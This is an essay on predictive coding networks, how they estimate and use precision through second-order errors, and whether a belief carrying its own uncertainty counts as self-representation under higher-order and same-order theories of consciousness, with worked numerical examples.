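# Precision, self-evidencing and self-representation in predictive coding networks

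## Predictive coding, active inference and states that represent themselves

Predictive coding is a theory of perception in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses its errors to improve the predictions. Engineers have since built artificial neural networks that work the same way. Separately, some philosophers of mind argue that what makes a mental state conscious is that it represents itself, or at least that another state of the same mind represents it. This idea is relevant to predictive coding because a predictive coding network does much of its computation on its own activity, including its predictions, their errors and, in most versions, an estimate of how far to trust either. The question is whether any of these computations gives the network a state that represents itself, or only a statistic of signals about the world.

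### Predicting the input

The problem behind predictive coding goes back to at least 1867, when the German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as an unconscious inference from effects on the senses to their causes outside. The inference is hard because many different objects could produce the same pattern on the retina. Predicting the pattern from the object is easier, because an object in a given light produces only one pattern. This makes it possible to start with a guess about the object, predict the pattern it would produce, compare that with the actual pattern, and revise the guess.

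Wiese and Metzinger (2017), in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, illustrate the procedure with a teacher who finds a note on his desk calling him an impostor. The note was written with a fountain pen in blue ink, and three students own such pens, each with a different brand of ink. The teacher guesses that student A wrote it, has A copy out the message, and compares the inks. He keeps his guess if they match and moves on to B if they differ. The culprit is the hidden cause, the note is the input, A's copy is the prediction, and the difference between the inks is the prediction error. The teacher's knowledge of which pen leaves which mark is a small generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce inputs.

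Wiese and Metzinger acknowledge that the comparison fails in some respects. The teacher is a person who deliberately tests only three suspects, and a mismatch only rules one out. A brain faces an unlimited number of possible causes in a world that keeps changing. It cannot test them one by one, so its errors have to indicate which way to adjust the estimate as well as that the estimate is wrong.

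In a predictive coding network, each level predicts the activity of the level below, and the lowest predicts the input itself. Some units hold the current estimate and others hold the error. The error passes up to the next level, which adjusts its estimate to reduce it. The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) describes the result as predictions at many scales, from fine sensory detail at the bottom to objects and whole scenes at the top. Reducing error accounts for both perception, in which the activity of the units changes quickly to fit the present input, and learning, in which the connections between them change slowly to fit inputs over time.

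Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed the hierarchical version of predictive coding in 1999 as a model of the visual cortex. They argued for it cautiously and partly indirectly, from similarities between the model's behaviour and known effects in visual cells. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024) traces how later researchers turned the model into a general method for training artificial networks using only local computations, in which each connection changes in response to signals available at that connection. It also advises caution about how closely the cortex follows the scheme. The term "predictive coding network" therefore covers both a hypothesis about brains and a class of software, and the question about self-representation arises for both.

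Fuller versions of predictive coding multiply each prediction error by its estimated precision, roughly the reliability of the signal, so a glimpse in fog corrects a prediction less than a clear view does.

Only the lowest level of the network has contact with the senses. Every other level predicts activity elsewhere in the same network, so read literally, nearly everything in the network is about the network. Wiese and Metzinger instead hold that the estimates function as representations of what is currently out there in the world. On their reading, a high-level estimate can be about a face, and the activity below it is only the means by which the face affects the estimate. That seems right for faces. But the network's estimates of its own reliability also depend on lower-level activity, and it is much less obvious whether they are about that activity or about something outside the network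 that causes it.

### Acting on the input

A mismatch between prediction and input can be removed by changing the prediction, which is perception as described so far, or by changing the input. For example, a person standing in the snow whose model predicts a warm body could come to predict a cold one, but would do better to put on a coat. Wiese and Metzinger count this kind of control among the core features of the theory, because organisms use it to keep quantities such as blood oxygen and blood sugar within the limits they need to survive.

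Active inference is the general theory built on this thought, and it owes most to the neuroscientist Karl Friston. On this theory perception, learning and action all reduce one quantity, free energy, which is a computable upper bound on how improbable the inputs are under the generative model. The system selects its actions for their expected results. (Friston and others also describe such a system as gathering evidence for its own model, or "self-evidencing".)

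When a system can act, its model also has to include its own body and actions among the causes of its input. To choose between the coat and the snow, it has to predict what it would sense after each, including the one it does not choose. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to assess consciousness in AI systems, accordingly describes the world model as containing a self-model, a representation of one unified entity that owns its parts, directs attention and persists through time. But a self-model need not be a state that represents itself, just as a map can show where its reader is standing without showing the map itself.

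### First-order, higher-order and same-order theories

Predictive coding by itself tries to explain how perceptual states get their contents, but not which of those states are conscious. Wiese and Metzinger expect most of the contents in the hierarchy to be unconscious. Chandaria and colleagues consider this gap decisive. In their view, until someone explains why some contents of the model are conscious and others are not, the theory may be useful to consciousness science without being a theory of consciousness. Theories that appeal to self-representation offer one way to fill the gap.

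David Armstrong gives the example of an absent-minded driver who "comes to" after some miles with no sense of having noticed the road. He must have been seeing it, or he would have crashed. Self-representational theories of consciousness try to explain what his seeing lacked.

First-order theorists such as Fred Dretske and Michael Tye hold that a perception is conscious when its fine-grained content is available to the processes that guide thought and action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* explains. The perception is a first-order representation, which means that it represents something other than the system's own representations, usually the world or the body. On this account, the system does not have to represent the perception itself for the perception to be conscious.

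Higher-order theorists hold that a conscious state is one whose subject is aware of being in it. They argue that being aware of a state involves representing it, so every conscious state needs a metarepresentation, a representation of another representation. In David Rosenthal's version, the metarepresentation is a thought. My perception of red is conscious when it causes in me, without any conscious inference, the thought that I am perceiving red. Rosenthal avoids a regress because that thought is normally unconscious, so it doesn't need a further thought to make it conscious. The condition about inference is needed because someone can infer that they are in a state without the state becoming conscious. Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, gives the standard case of a patient who learns in therapy that he has a repressed emotion. He now represents the emotion,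 but it remains unconscious.

On Rosenthal's account, the thought and its target are two states, and either can occur without the other. He accepts that the thought that one is in pain is therefore enough for a conscious experience of pain, even when there is no pain for the thought to be about. He cites dental patients who report pain under the drill although the relevant nerve is dead. Critics reply that fear may have made these patients vividly imagine pain or caused a real first-order pain, and the dental cases alone do not rule out either possibility.

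Same-order theories, also called self-representational theories, deny that there are two independent states. Philosophers usually trace them to Franz Brentano, who argued in 1874 that hearing a sound is a single mental act with two objects. The primary object is the sound, and the secondary object is the hearing itself, which he said the act apprehends "incidentally and as something additional". Brentano thought this was true of every mental act and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano* notes, concluded that there are no unconscious ones. Later same-order theorists mostly keep the two-object structure but reject the conclusion that every mental act is conscious.

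Seron (2012), in *Conscious, Mental, Intentional*, doubts the structure itself. Someone who sees a tree sees only the tree, and noticing that she sees it is a further act of reflection. Surely one can also consciously imagine Santa Claus without representing anything else. Such disputes are hard to settle because each side appeals to what experience is like. Seron (2021), in *Consciousness and Representation*, observes that even attributing the structure to Brentano is an interpretation, though a common one with strong apparent support in his text.

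Kriegel raises a different difficulty, which bears more directly on networks. In the boldest version of the same-order theory, the conscious state is identical to the representation of it, so it is a reflexive state, one that represents itself. Kriegel asks how such a state could exist, since the usual naturalistic accounts explain representation by a causal relation between the representation and what it represents, and no state causes itself. A milder version makes the awareness part of the state, much as believing that the weather is nice is part of being glad that it is. The problem remains, because a state does not stand in causal relations to its own logical parts either. Kriegel also considers a state with two parts, one of which represents the other. A causal link between the parts looks possible, but he admits that this view may then differ from the higher-order theory only in what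 it calls the conscious state.

A network with feedback does not easily avoid this problem. Its activity does act back on itself, but the activity at one moment affects the activity at the next, and those are two different states.

Peter Carruthers once proposed an alternative, in which what a state represents depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it. A perception of green that is available to a faculty for thinking about experiences would then represent both green and the experience of green. Carruthers has since abandoned higher-order theories and now defends a first-order view. His proposal still matters here because, if it is right, nobody could tell whether a state represents itself by inspecting that state alone.

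The question about predictive coding makes sense even if none of these theories is true. If Dretske was right, a network might have many reflexive states without being any closer to consciousness because of them.

### What representation requires

In the loosest usage, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare the concept across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy in *Use and usability*. They note that by this standard a person's heart rate represents her excitement, and causes represent their effects as much as the reverse. The usage is harmless in machine learning, where researchers mostly want to compare the layers of a network. But it is useless for deciding which networks represent themselves, because the activity of nearly every unit in a network depends on that of other units, so every network would qualify.

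The loose usage leaves no room for mistakes. Baker and colleagues give the case of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. She reaches left for an object on her right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet her visual states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's. Dretske's usage rules out error by definition. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. But representations can be false, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers often regard this capacity as essential to representation. Teleological theories try to explain it by function, so that a state is wrong when it fails to do what it is there to do.

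A representation should also affect what the system does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adopts three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the state carries information about something, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state could misrepresent the thing. The paper applies them to a small computational model. The model receives a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to determine whether the two pairs agree, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. One intermediate variable tracks whether the faces have the same expression. Normally its value is correct, and the model's answer depends on it. If an experimenter sets it to "different" while both faces are smiling, it misrepresents the faces and the answer is wrong too.

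The example rests on the explicit assumption that the inputs already stand for shapes and faces. When a network computes a quantity from its own errors, much of the dispute is about what the inputs stand for.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the condition that a representation must be capable of error. It argues that if representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure, neither explains anything alone, so a capacity for error need not be among the signs used to recognise a representation. That may be fair when the question is whether a system has representations at all, but it is less helpful for deciding what a given state is about. A state that varies with a face also varies with the signals from the face, and these two candidate contents differ only in what would count as a mistake. This report therefore keeps the stricter requirement that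 a representation has a content that can be false and that guides what the system does.

This also applies to representations of oneself. The teacher's belief that A wrote the note is false if B wrote it, but his belief that he is sure of A's guilt is false if he is wavering, whoever wrote the note. A metarepresentation must be capable of the second kind of error.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

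Suppose the teacher's face reddens as he grows agitated. An observant student could use the redness as information about him, but it need not affect how he conducts the inquiry. Similarly, a researcher may be able to tell from a network layer's total activity how surprising the last input was, even if no other part of the network uses that total.

Suppose the teacher becomes slower to accuse students after making several false accusations. Some process in him keeps a running score of his misses, which affects how readily he accuses. This statistic is computed from his own guesses and guides his behavior, but it isn't necessarily about his guesses. It could equally be described as representing how hard his students are to catch, or as a setting with no content. A network that averages its recent squared errors, and uses that average to adjust how strongly it responds to the next error, has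 a statistic of the same sort.

Suppose he now thinks, "My suspicion of A is only a hunch." This thought represents one of his own states, and it is false if the suspicion is a firm conviction. Because the suspicion is itself a representation, the thought is a metarepresentation. A feeling of hunger also represents his own condition, but it is a first-order representation because an empty stomach doesn't represent anything. A robot's reading of its battery is first-order for the same reason.

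To be a reflexive state, the suspicion that A wrote the note would have to include something about that very suspicion in its own content, and a second thought about the suspicion would not be enough.

These descriptions are easy to confuse because one state can fit several of them. A network may compute a number from its own errors, but it takes a further argument to show that the number is about those errors, because knowing what a number is computed from is not enough to know what would make it false. It takes another argument to show that the network represents itself.

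The requirement that content can be false is especially awkward for reflexive states. Brentano held that inner perception is infallible. But a state that represented only its own occurrence could never be wrong, so by the standard above it would hardly count as representing itself. To meet that standard, a reflexive state has to attribute to itself something it might lack, such as accuracy or reliability. Theories that divide the state into parts do leave room for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Vincent Picciuto's objection to Kriegel that a perception of green could combine with the judgement "I am experiencing yellow". Picciuto meant this as a fault in the theory, but by the present standard the possibility of error is also what makes the judgement a representation. However, a judgement that can be wrong about the perception in this way begins to look like a second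 state.

According to the positive proposal, a predictive coding network that models the reliability of its own predictions, or its own future states, thereby acquires states about its own representations, and some of these states are about themselves. The Beautiful Loop Theory, which Chandaria and colleagues describe, is one form of this proposal. According to the deflationary proposal, these states are statistics that the network uses to weigh evidence and select actions, and any content they have is about the world or the body.

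## How a network estimates and uses precision

The two proposals differ on what a network's estimates of reliability are about, but both are compatible with the same account of how the network computes them. Most of the computation follows from the assumption that each level predicts a range of values for the level below, not just a single value.

### The energy of a Gaussian prediction

Suppose the prediction is a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ. Its variance measures how widely values scatter around the mean, and its precision λ is one divided by the variance. If the actual activity is x, the prediction error is e = x − μ, and the prediction gave x the probability density

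p(x) = √(λ/2π) · exp(−λe²/2).

A good model makes what actually happens probable. In practice it is easier to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability, because this turns a product of many probabilities into a sum. For one Gaussian prediction, leaving out a constant, the result is

E = ½λe² − ½ log λ.

In *Precision estimation and second-order prediction errors in cortical circuits*, Granier, Petrovici and colleagues (2023) sum this over all the units and levels of a network and call the total its energy. This energy is a simpler quantity related to free energy, suited to a network that settles on one best estimate instead of keeping a distribution over all possible ones.

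The first term makes an error add more to the energy when the precision is higher. An error of 2 adds 2 at a precision of 1, but 8 at a precision of 4. With this term alone, a network could reduce its energy to zero by setting every precision to zero, which amounts to predicting that anything might happen. The second term prevents this, because −½ log λ grows without limit as the precision approaches zero. For an error of 2, the total energy is 2.0 at a precision of 1, about 1.2 at 0.25, and about 2.3 at 0.01. It is lowest at 0.25, which is one divided by the squared error. Over many inputs, the best precision is one divided by the average squared error, so a network that minimises E ends up with precisions that match the usual size of its errors.

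### A worked example

An estimate in the middle of the network has to fit both the prediction from above and the evidence from below. Let the estimate be u, the prediction from above μ with precision λₚ, and the observation x with sensory precision λₛ. The part of the energy that depends on u is

½λₚ(u − μ)² + ½λₛ(x − u)².

To reduce it, the network changes u in proportion to

λₛ(x − u) − λₚ(u − μ).

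This is precision weighting, applied here to both errors.

Suppose a model predicts an outdoor temperature of 0 degrees with a precision of 1, and a thermometer reads 10 with a sensory precision of 4, which means it is typically off by about half a degree. The estimate starts at 0, where the reading pulls it up with a force of 4 × 10 = 40 and the prediction does not pull. It settles at 8, where the reading pulls up with 4 × 2 = 8 and the prediction pulls down with 1 × 8 = 8. If the sensory precision is only 0.25, so the thermometer is typically off by two degrees, the estimate settles at 2, where both forces equal 2.

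In general, the resting point is the precision-weighted average (λₚμ + λₛx)/(λₚ + λₛ). The posterior precision, which measures how narrow the resulting belief is, is the sum of the two precisions, which is 5 with the good thermometer and 1.25 with the bad one. The precisions affect the estimate only through their ratio, so with the good thermometer, multiplying both by ten would leave the estimate at 8 but raise the posterior precision to 50.

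The network can reach 8 without any unit that holds the posterior precision, 5. That precision is the curvature of the energy, which is how steeply the energy rises on either side of the resting point. Granier and colleagues' network also computes a single best estimate rather than a full posterior distribution. It explicitly computes the precision of its predictions, but not of the belief it arrives at.

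The posterior precision also does not depend on whether the prediction and the reading agree. A reading of 10 is ten standard deviations from the prediction, which is good reason to suspect the thermometer or the forecast. Yet the model's precision still rises from 1 to 5, as it would if the thermometer had read 0. A network with fixed precisions can thus become more certain even when there is evidence that its precisions are wrong. To avoid this, it has to use the size of its errors to revise the precisions.

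### Where the precision comes from

In the simplest networks the designer chooses the precision and it never changes. More often the network learns the precision slowly, along with its connection weights. Such a network can learn how reliable a thermometer is on average. But an animal that walks out of daylight into a cave needs to immediately trust its eyes less. A slowly learned precision would fall only after many bad predictions, and would then be too low when the animal came out again.

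Granier and colleagues therefore have the network compute precision afresh from its current activity, which they say only a few earlier models had done. In their model each area sends two kinds of signal to the area below. If r stands for the firing rates in the higher area, then

predicted mean = Wr,  precision = Ar,

where W and A are two separate sets of connection weights. The weights change slowly, but the precision changes as soon as the firing rates do. Activity that represents a cave can lower the precision of predictions about visual detail, and activity that represents daylight can raise it again.

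Granier, Petrovici and colleagues explain in *Confidence and second-order errors in cortical circuits* (2024), the published version of the work, that precision affects the estimate in two ways. The precision of the prediction from above matters because a network that represents a forest can predict trees with high precision, while one that represents a city neighbourhood has to rely more on its sensory input. The precision of the predictions sent below matters because trees vary more in colour than in structure, so an error about structure should change the estimate that something is a tree more than an error about colour. In the thermometer example, these two precisions are λₚ and λₛ. The model divides the incoming error by λₚ and multiplies it by λₛ, which gives the same resting point as before.

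Granier and colleagues call this precision "confidence" in the published paper. They caution that they do not mean the everyday feeling of being sure, although they think such a feeling might emerge from quantities like this one.

Precision computed in this way depends on the network's current estimate of its surroundings, which can be wrong. If the network infers a lit room when it is in a dark cave, it will also assign too much precision to visual input. Granier and colleagues simulated a network that combined a prior with noisy data while computing the data's precision from its own changing estimate. They compared it with an ideal calculation that had the true precisions, a version that used the average precision over all contexts, and a version that ignored precision. They describe the network's result as approximately Bayes-optimal, meaning close to the best estimate that the prior and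 the data allow.

### Second-order errors

The weights that produce the precision also have to be learned, and the energy supplies the rule. Lowering E by changing λ means changing λ in proportion to

δ = ½(1/λ − e²).

The second-order error, δ = ½(1/λ − ε²), compares the expected variance, 1/λ, with the squared prediction error, ε². If the precision λ is 4, the expected variance is 0.25. An error of 1 then gives δ = ½(0.25 − 1) = −0.375, so the precision should fall. An error of 0.5 gives δ = 0, and an error of zero gives δ = +0.125, which raises the precision a little. One large error can therefore lower the precision by much more than one perfect prediction can raise it.

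Each weight in A changes in proportion to the product of its current value, the second-order error in the lower area, and the firing rate of the unit it comes from. Suppose one higher unit is active at a rate of 1, its weight is 4, and the learning rate is 0.1. A prediction error of 1 then gives a second-order error of −0.375, which changes the weight by 0.1 × 4 × (−0.375) × 1 = −0.15, so the precision will be 3.85 the next time that unit is active. Weights from inactive units do not change, which lets the network learn separate precisions for caves and daylight. Multiplying by the current weight makes the changes shrink as the weight approaches zero. This keeps the precision from becoming negative, which is impossible for an inverse variance.

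The prediction weights W follow a similar rule, in which the precision multiplies the ordinary prediction error. The same error therefore changes the weights less when the prediction had low precision, because the error may only be noise.

Even a network whose precision is exactly right will have second-order errors nearly all the time. With a true precision of 4, a prediction error of 0.2 gives a second-order error of about +0.1, and a prediction error of 0.8 gives about −0.2. The precision is right if the second-order errors average zero over many inputs, so a single one is weak evidence that the network is badly calibrated.

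Granier and colleagues tested the rules on two areas of 100 units each. A randomly chosen context set the activity in the higher area and the mean and variance of the activity in the lower one. The network learned the right means when the precision was held at 1, and the right precisions when it was given the correct means. Testing the rules one at a time makes the problem easier, because error in a mean that is still being learned adds to the estimated variance.

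### Telling two classes apart by their spread

Second-order errors adjust weights and also travel up to the higher area through the same connections that carry precision down. There they combine with the ordinary errors to change the current estimate, so the higher area settles on a state that predicts the right amount of scatter as well as the right mean.

The clearest demonstration uses a very small network, with two lower units for the horizontal and vertical position of a point and two higher units for the point's class. In one task, both classes are centred at zero, but the variance in each direction is 9 for one class and 1/3 for the other. Granier and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 points from each class, then gave it unlabelled points to see which higher unit became more active.

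Both classes predict the same point, so the ordinary prediction error is the same whichever class the network chooses, but the energy differs. For a point 3 units to the right of the centre, the energy is about 12.4 for the narrow class and about 2.7 for the wide one. For a point 0.3 units from the centre, it is about −1.0 for the narrow class and about 2.2 for the wide one.

The second-order errors turn this difference into a change of activity. Suppose the network first assigns the distant point to the narrow class. The squared error in the horizontal direction is 9, but the expected variance is 1/3, which gives a large negative second-order error. This error reaches each higher unit in proportion to that unit's precision weight, which is 3 for the narrow class and 1/9 for the wide one. The narrow-class unit is therefore pushed down 27 times as strongly as the wide-class unit, and the network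 settles on the wide class.

In a second task both classes again share a centre, but one spreads out horizontally and the other vertically. The network with second-order errors solved both tasks, while the same network with classical predictive coding solved neither. Because the classes overlap, even a classifier given the exact variances would be right only about 92% of the time on the first task and 70% on the second, against 50% for guessing.

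The result concerns only what one layer can do. An ordinary network with an extra layer between input and output can also learn to separate a narrow cluster from a wide one, without second-order errors. But the simulation does show that precision can do more than strengthen or weaken other signals, because a mismatch in precision determines which class the network assigns to a point.

### A possible cortical circuit

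If the cortex works like this, some of its cells should carry precision and others second-order errors. Granier and colleagues propose that pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, fill both roles. Those in layer 6 would hold the current estimate and send predictions and precisions to lower areas. In layer 3, one group would compute ordinary errors weighted by precision, and another would compute second-order errors.

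The network weights prediction errors through two types of interneuron, called VIP and SST. Signals from above excite the VIP cells, which suppress the SST cells that would otherwise suppress the cells carrying prediction errors. More VIP activity therefore means a stronger response to error. As evidence, Granier and colleagues cite recordings from rodents in which VIP cells became more active, and SST cells near the cortical surface less active, as a stimulus was repeated. The model predicts this if repetition makes the stimulus more predictable, though repetition may affect these cells for other reasons.

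The evidence for cells that carry second-order errors is weaker. Granier and colleagues suggest a class of pyramidal cells near the surface of the cortex that express the gene *Agmat*, mainly because nobody has proposed another function for them. They also acknowledge that the circuit needs implausibly exact one-to-one connections between cells, and that the second-order errors would have to reach the top-down synapses onto the interneurons, where the learning takes place. They propose a better test, in which subjects have to recognise a context by the spread of what they see. One context might show lines at 38, 40 and 42 degrees and another at 10, 40 and 70. Because the averages are the same, only the spread distinguishes the contexts, so a brain that uses second-order errors should show them during this task.

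In *Uncertainty-modulated prediction errors in cortical microcircuits*, Wilmes, Petrovici and colleagues (2025) simulate a simpler related model, a circuit in the upper layers of the cortex with two classes of interneuron. One class provides subtractive inhibition, which can take the prediction away from the input. The other provides divisive inhibition, which can then scale down the error when uncertainty is high. In her talk *Uncertainty-aware predictive processing*, Wilmes explains that the circuit learns means and variances locally, and that its learning rate adapts as a result. The editors of the journal eLife call the model compelling, but note that it relies on many assumptions and that nobody has compared it directly with data.

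### Precision and attention

In 2010 Harriet Feldman and Karl Friston proposed that attention is the process of estimating and adjusting precision. They simulated an experiment in which a cue marks the side where a target will probably appear, and people respond faster to targets on that side. The simulated cue raised the expected precision of signals from the marked side. Errors from that side then had more effect on the estimate, and the simulated responses were faster.

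Granier and colleagues use a simple form of this identification, in which prediction is the mean of the predicted distribution and attention is its inverse variance. Because their model has a separate precision for each unit, attention can favour one feature, such as shape, over another, such as colour. A single precision for a whole area would make the area respond more or less strongly to everything at once. They suggest that a neuromodulator, a chemical that acts on many cells together, could produce this area-wide effect.

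Some of the evidence comes from research on how people sense their own bodies. *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* (Limanowski, Adams and colleagues, 2024) discusses the rubber hand illusion, in which people who see a fake hand next to their own hidden hand come to feel that the fake hand is theirs. Vision normally gives a more precise estimate of where a hand is than the sense of limb position does, so a precision-weighted average moves towards the fake hand. But studies of brain activity suggest that the brain also increases this difference in precision, by damping signals from the real hand and giving more weight to vision. People can also deliberately rely more on the seen or the felt position of a hand when the two conflict, and activity over the corresponding sensory areas changes to match. Fixed precisions cannot easily explain this, since the eyes and joints are as reliable as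 before.

The same finding raises a problem for identifying attention with precision. People usually attend to what is relevant, which is not always what is reliable. Someone straining to hear a faint voice on a bad line is attending to a very noisy signal. One experiment that Granier and colleagues propose has the same ambiguity, because its cue indicates whether vision or touch is relevant to a decision, and they expect larger error responses for the relevant sense. Their model can accommodate this if "precision" means how precisely the answer to the current question predicts the signals from each sense. An irrelevant sense then has low precision, however sharp its signals are, because the answer does not predict them. The faint voice can likewise merit attention because the caller's words predict its sound better than they predict anything else in the room. This reply works, but it makes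 precision depend on the question as well as on the signal's reliability.

### The precisions of active inference

Systems that act need more than one kind of precision. Limanowski and colleagues explain that every probability distribution in a generative model has its own precision. Their example is an American football player who has to choose a play, keep track of his teammates and control his throwing arm. Active inference models of such a player commonly distinguish sensory precision, transition precision and policy precision.

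Sensory precision, λₛ in the thermometer example, also helps to explain how a movement begins in active inference. The brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm while the arm is still down, and spinal reflexes then move the arm to make the prediction true. At first, however, sensory signals correctly indicate that the arm is not moving. If these signals had high precision, the brain would revise its prediction and the arm would stay down. Limanowski and colleagues therefore describe sensory attenuation, a temporary reduction in sensory precision, as a requirement for movement. They note that this requirement is peculiar to active inference. Sensory attenuation is also important in the rival theory of optimal motor control, which explains it by a different mechanism.

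Transition precision measures how reliably one state of the world leads to the next. It is high for a teammate running a well-practised route and low for a loose ball bouncing on the grass. When the prior in the thermometer example comes from the previous moment, transition precision helps determine λₚ. A system that treats the world as changing unpredictably therefore gives more weight to its latest input, even if its senses are no better than before.

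Policy precision applies to models that choose between plans, which are sequences of actions. These models give each plan a score for its expected results, and a lower score is better. The probability of choosing a plan with score G is proportional to exp(−γG), where γ is the policy precision. If two plans have scores of 1 and 2, the system chooses the better one with a probability of about 73% when γ is 1, 98% when γ is 4 and 56% when γ is 0.25. "Precision" here means how strongly the probabilities favour one option over the others, because a choice between separate options has no variance to invert. Policy precision determines how strongly the system's evaluations of its plans affect what it does, whereas the other two precisions measure how reliable a signal is or how predictable the world is.

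## Whether a belief that carries its own uncertainty represents itself

Posterior precision looks more like self-representation by a state than any other quantity in a predictive coding model does. Unlike sensory or policy precision, it belongs to the belief it characterises. A belief that the temperature is 8 degrees, held with a precision of 5, seems to include an assessment of itself.

### Two meanings of "second-order"

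The idea that a belief carrying its own uncertainty represents itself is appealing partly because "second-order" is ambiguous. In statistics, the second moment of a distribution, taken around the mean, is its variance. The second-order errors in Granier and colleagues' network are second-order in this sense, because they compare a variance with a squared error. Philosophers call a thought second-order when it is about another thought. The variance of heights in a school is a second-order statistic, but it describes the children's heights and not anyone's opinion of them. Similarly, the third moment of a distribution measures its lopsidedness, and a lopsided belief is not thereby a third-order thought.

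The forecast "There is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow" expresses uncertainty, but it is about rain, whereas "My forecast is unreliable" is about the forecast. Meteorologists can score the first by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for a dry day), which gives a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. They don't need to know anything about the forecaster to do this. Checking the second statement requires the forecaster's record, and it can be true even if it rains. Two forecasters may both say 70%, one using a model with years of good results and the other guessing. They make the same claim about the rain, but only the second has reason to add that her forecast is unreliable.

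The width of a Gaussian belief works like the 70%. A belief with a mean of 8 and a precision of 5 gives a 95% probability to temperatures between about 7.1 and 8.9 degrees, which is a claim about the temperature. One could rephrase it as "my estimate is within 0.9 degrees of the truth", which mentions the estimate. But as long as the estimate is 8, both versions are true in the same circumstances, so anyone defending the positive proposal needs a reason to prefer the second.

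### The argument from width

One argument that a belief represents itself starts from its width, which the system encodes and uses. According to this argument, a system represents whatever it encodes and uses, so the belief represents its own width and, in that respect, itself.

Few would dispute that beliefs have widths. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2022) defines uncertainty as a property of an observer's belief about the world, unlike most of the quantities that perception represents. This definition helps the argument, because a state that represents uncertainty would seem to represent something about a belief. An earlier version of the paper called uncertainty a property of the relation between the world and an observer. That wording helps less, because such a relation depends on the world as well as on the belief.

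Only some systems encode the width. Granier and colleagues' network does not have to, and neither do many other models that settle on a single best estimate, so the argument fails immediately for these networks. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) lists one of Friston's models, from 2005, among those that compute only the most probable value, and the paper's own theory does not count such single values as probabilistic representations.

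The evidence is better for brains. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Geurts and others in which people viewed faint striped patterns and reported the orientation of the stripes and how uncertain they were. The experimenters used activity in early visual cortex to calculate a probability distribution over orientations for each trial. The distribution tended to be wider when people reported more uncertainty.

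*Is perception probabilistic?* (Rahnev, Block and colleagues, 2021) presents a debate between two defenders of probabilistic perception, Janneke Jehee and Rachel Denison, and two sceptics, Dobromir Rahnev and Ned Block. Jehee and Denison cite other experiments, on humans and monkeys, in which the width of the decoded distribution predicted decisions. The most likely orientation did not change with uncertainty, so it could not have produced this effect, and neither could obvious substitutes such as image contrast.

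Some systems probably encode and use the widths of their beliefs, but it is much less clear that they therefore represent them. Jehee and Denison define representation in nearly these terms. They count a variable as represented if one can express it as a function of the neural response and if later areas read it out when a task requires it. But they acknowledge that this is a minimal definition, on which even the retina represents the orientation of a stimulus. It suits their question of what information is available for decisions, but it is too generous for deciding what a state is about.

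For example, the teacher could suspect student A only weakly, and look for more evidence as a result, without ever thinking that his suspicion is weak.

Rahnev and Block give a more extreme example, a single-celled organism with two sensors. One detects a molecule given off by a food, and the other detects a different molecule whose concentration happens to rise and fall with the precision of the first sensor. When the sum of the two signals exceeds a threshold, the organism moves forward. An observer could describe it as approaching the food only when it is sure the food is there. The organism encodes something that varies with its own reliability, and this affects its behaviour, but the second sensor may have evolved to detect another food.

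Lippl and colleagues warn that under a loose enough definition, every representation counts as probabilistic. For example, if a neuron fires in proportion to a car's speed, anyone who knows how noisy the neuron is can work out a distribution over speeds from its firing rate. If such a distribution were enough for self-representation, this neuron would represent itself too.

The argument's conclusion also fails the requirement that a representation can be false, since a belief with a precision of 5 cannot be wrong about having that precision. It could be wrong about how reliable it is. For example, if the true temperature typically differs from such estimates by a full degree, the precision should have been 1. A defender should therefore say that the belief represents its own reliability, but this no longer follows from the fact that the system encodes and uses the width.

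### What the width leaves out

In the linear-Gaussian case, where every distribution is Gaussian and every prediction is a linear function of its cause, posterior precision depends only on the precisions of the prior and the likelihood. It therefore does not respond when the inference goes badly, though one would expect it to if it represented how reliable the present belief is.

Suppose a model predicts 0 degrees with a precision of 1 and then receives readings from two thermometers, each with a precision of 4. If both read 0, the posterior has a mean of 0 and a precision of 9. If one reads 10 and the other reads −10, at least one must be badly wrong, but the posterior has the same mean and precision.

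The precision also doesn't show whether the estimate has converged. In the earlier example with one good thermometer, the energy has the same curvature everywhere, so the precision was already 5 when the estimate had only reached 3 on its way to 8. An engineer could have calculated that precision before anyone read the thermometer.

This result depends on known precisions and Gaussian shapes, and the widths of other posteriors do vary with the data. Suppose someone considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely, then tosses it ten times. The standard deviation of her belief about the chance of heads is about 0.14 if five tosses came up heads, and about 0.08 if all ten did. Likewise, a model that allowed for broken thermometers would become less certain after readings of 10 and −10. The linear-Gaussian case therefore shows only that a belief can have a width, and a system can use it,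 without the width reflecting how that particular inference went. In the other cases the width does depend on the evidence, but it can still be a measure of how tightly the evidence constrains the coin's bias or the temperature.

### Stricter tests for representing uncertainty

Neuroscientists who look for uncertainty in the brain usually require more than its encoding and use. Walker and colleagues propose four criteria: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Suppose some neurons become more active as a person becomes less certain about the orientation of a pattern. Their activity is then sensitive to uncertainty. Low contrast also makes people uncertain, so the activity is specific only if it still follows uncertainty when the contrast is fixed. It is invariant if it stays the same when irrelevant features change but the uncertainty does not. It is functional if it affects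 behaviour, for example by making the person rely more on prior knowledge.

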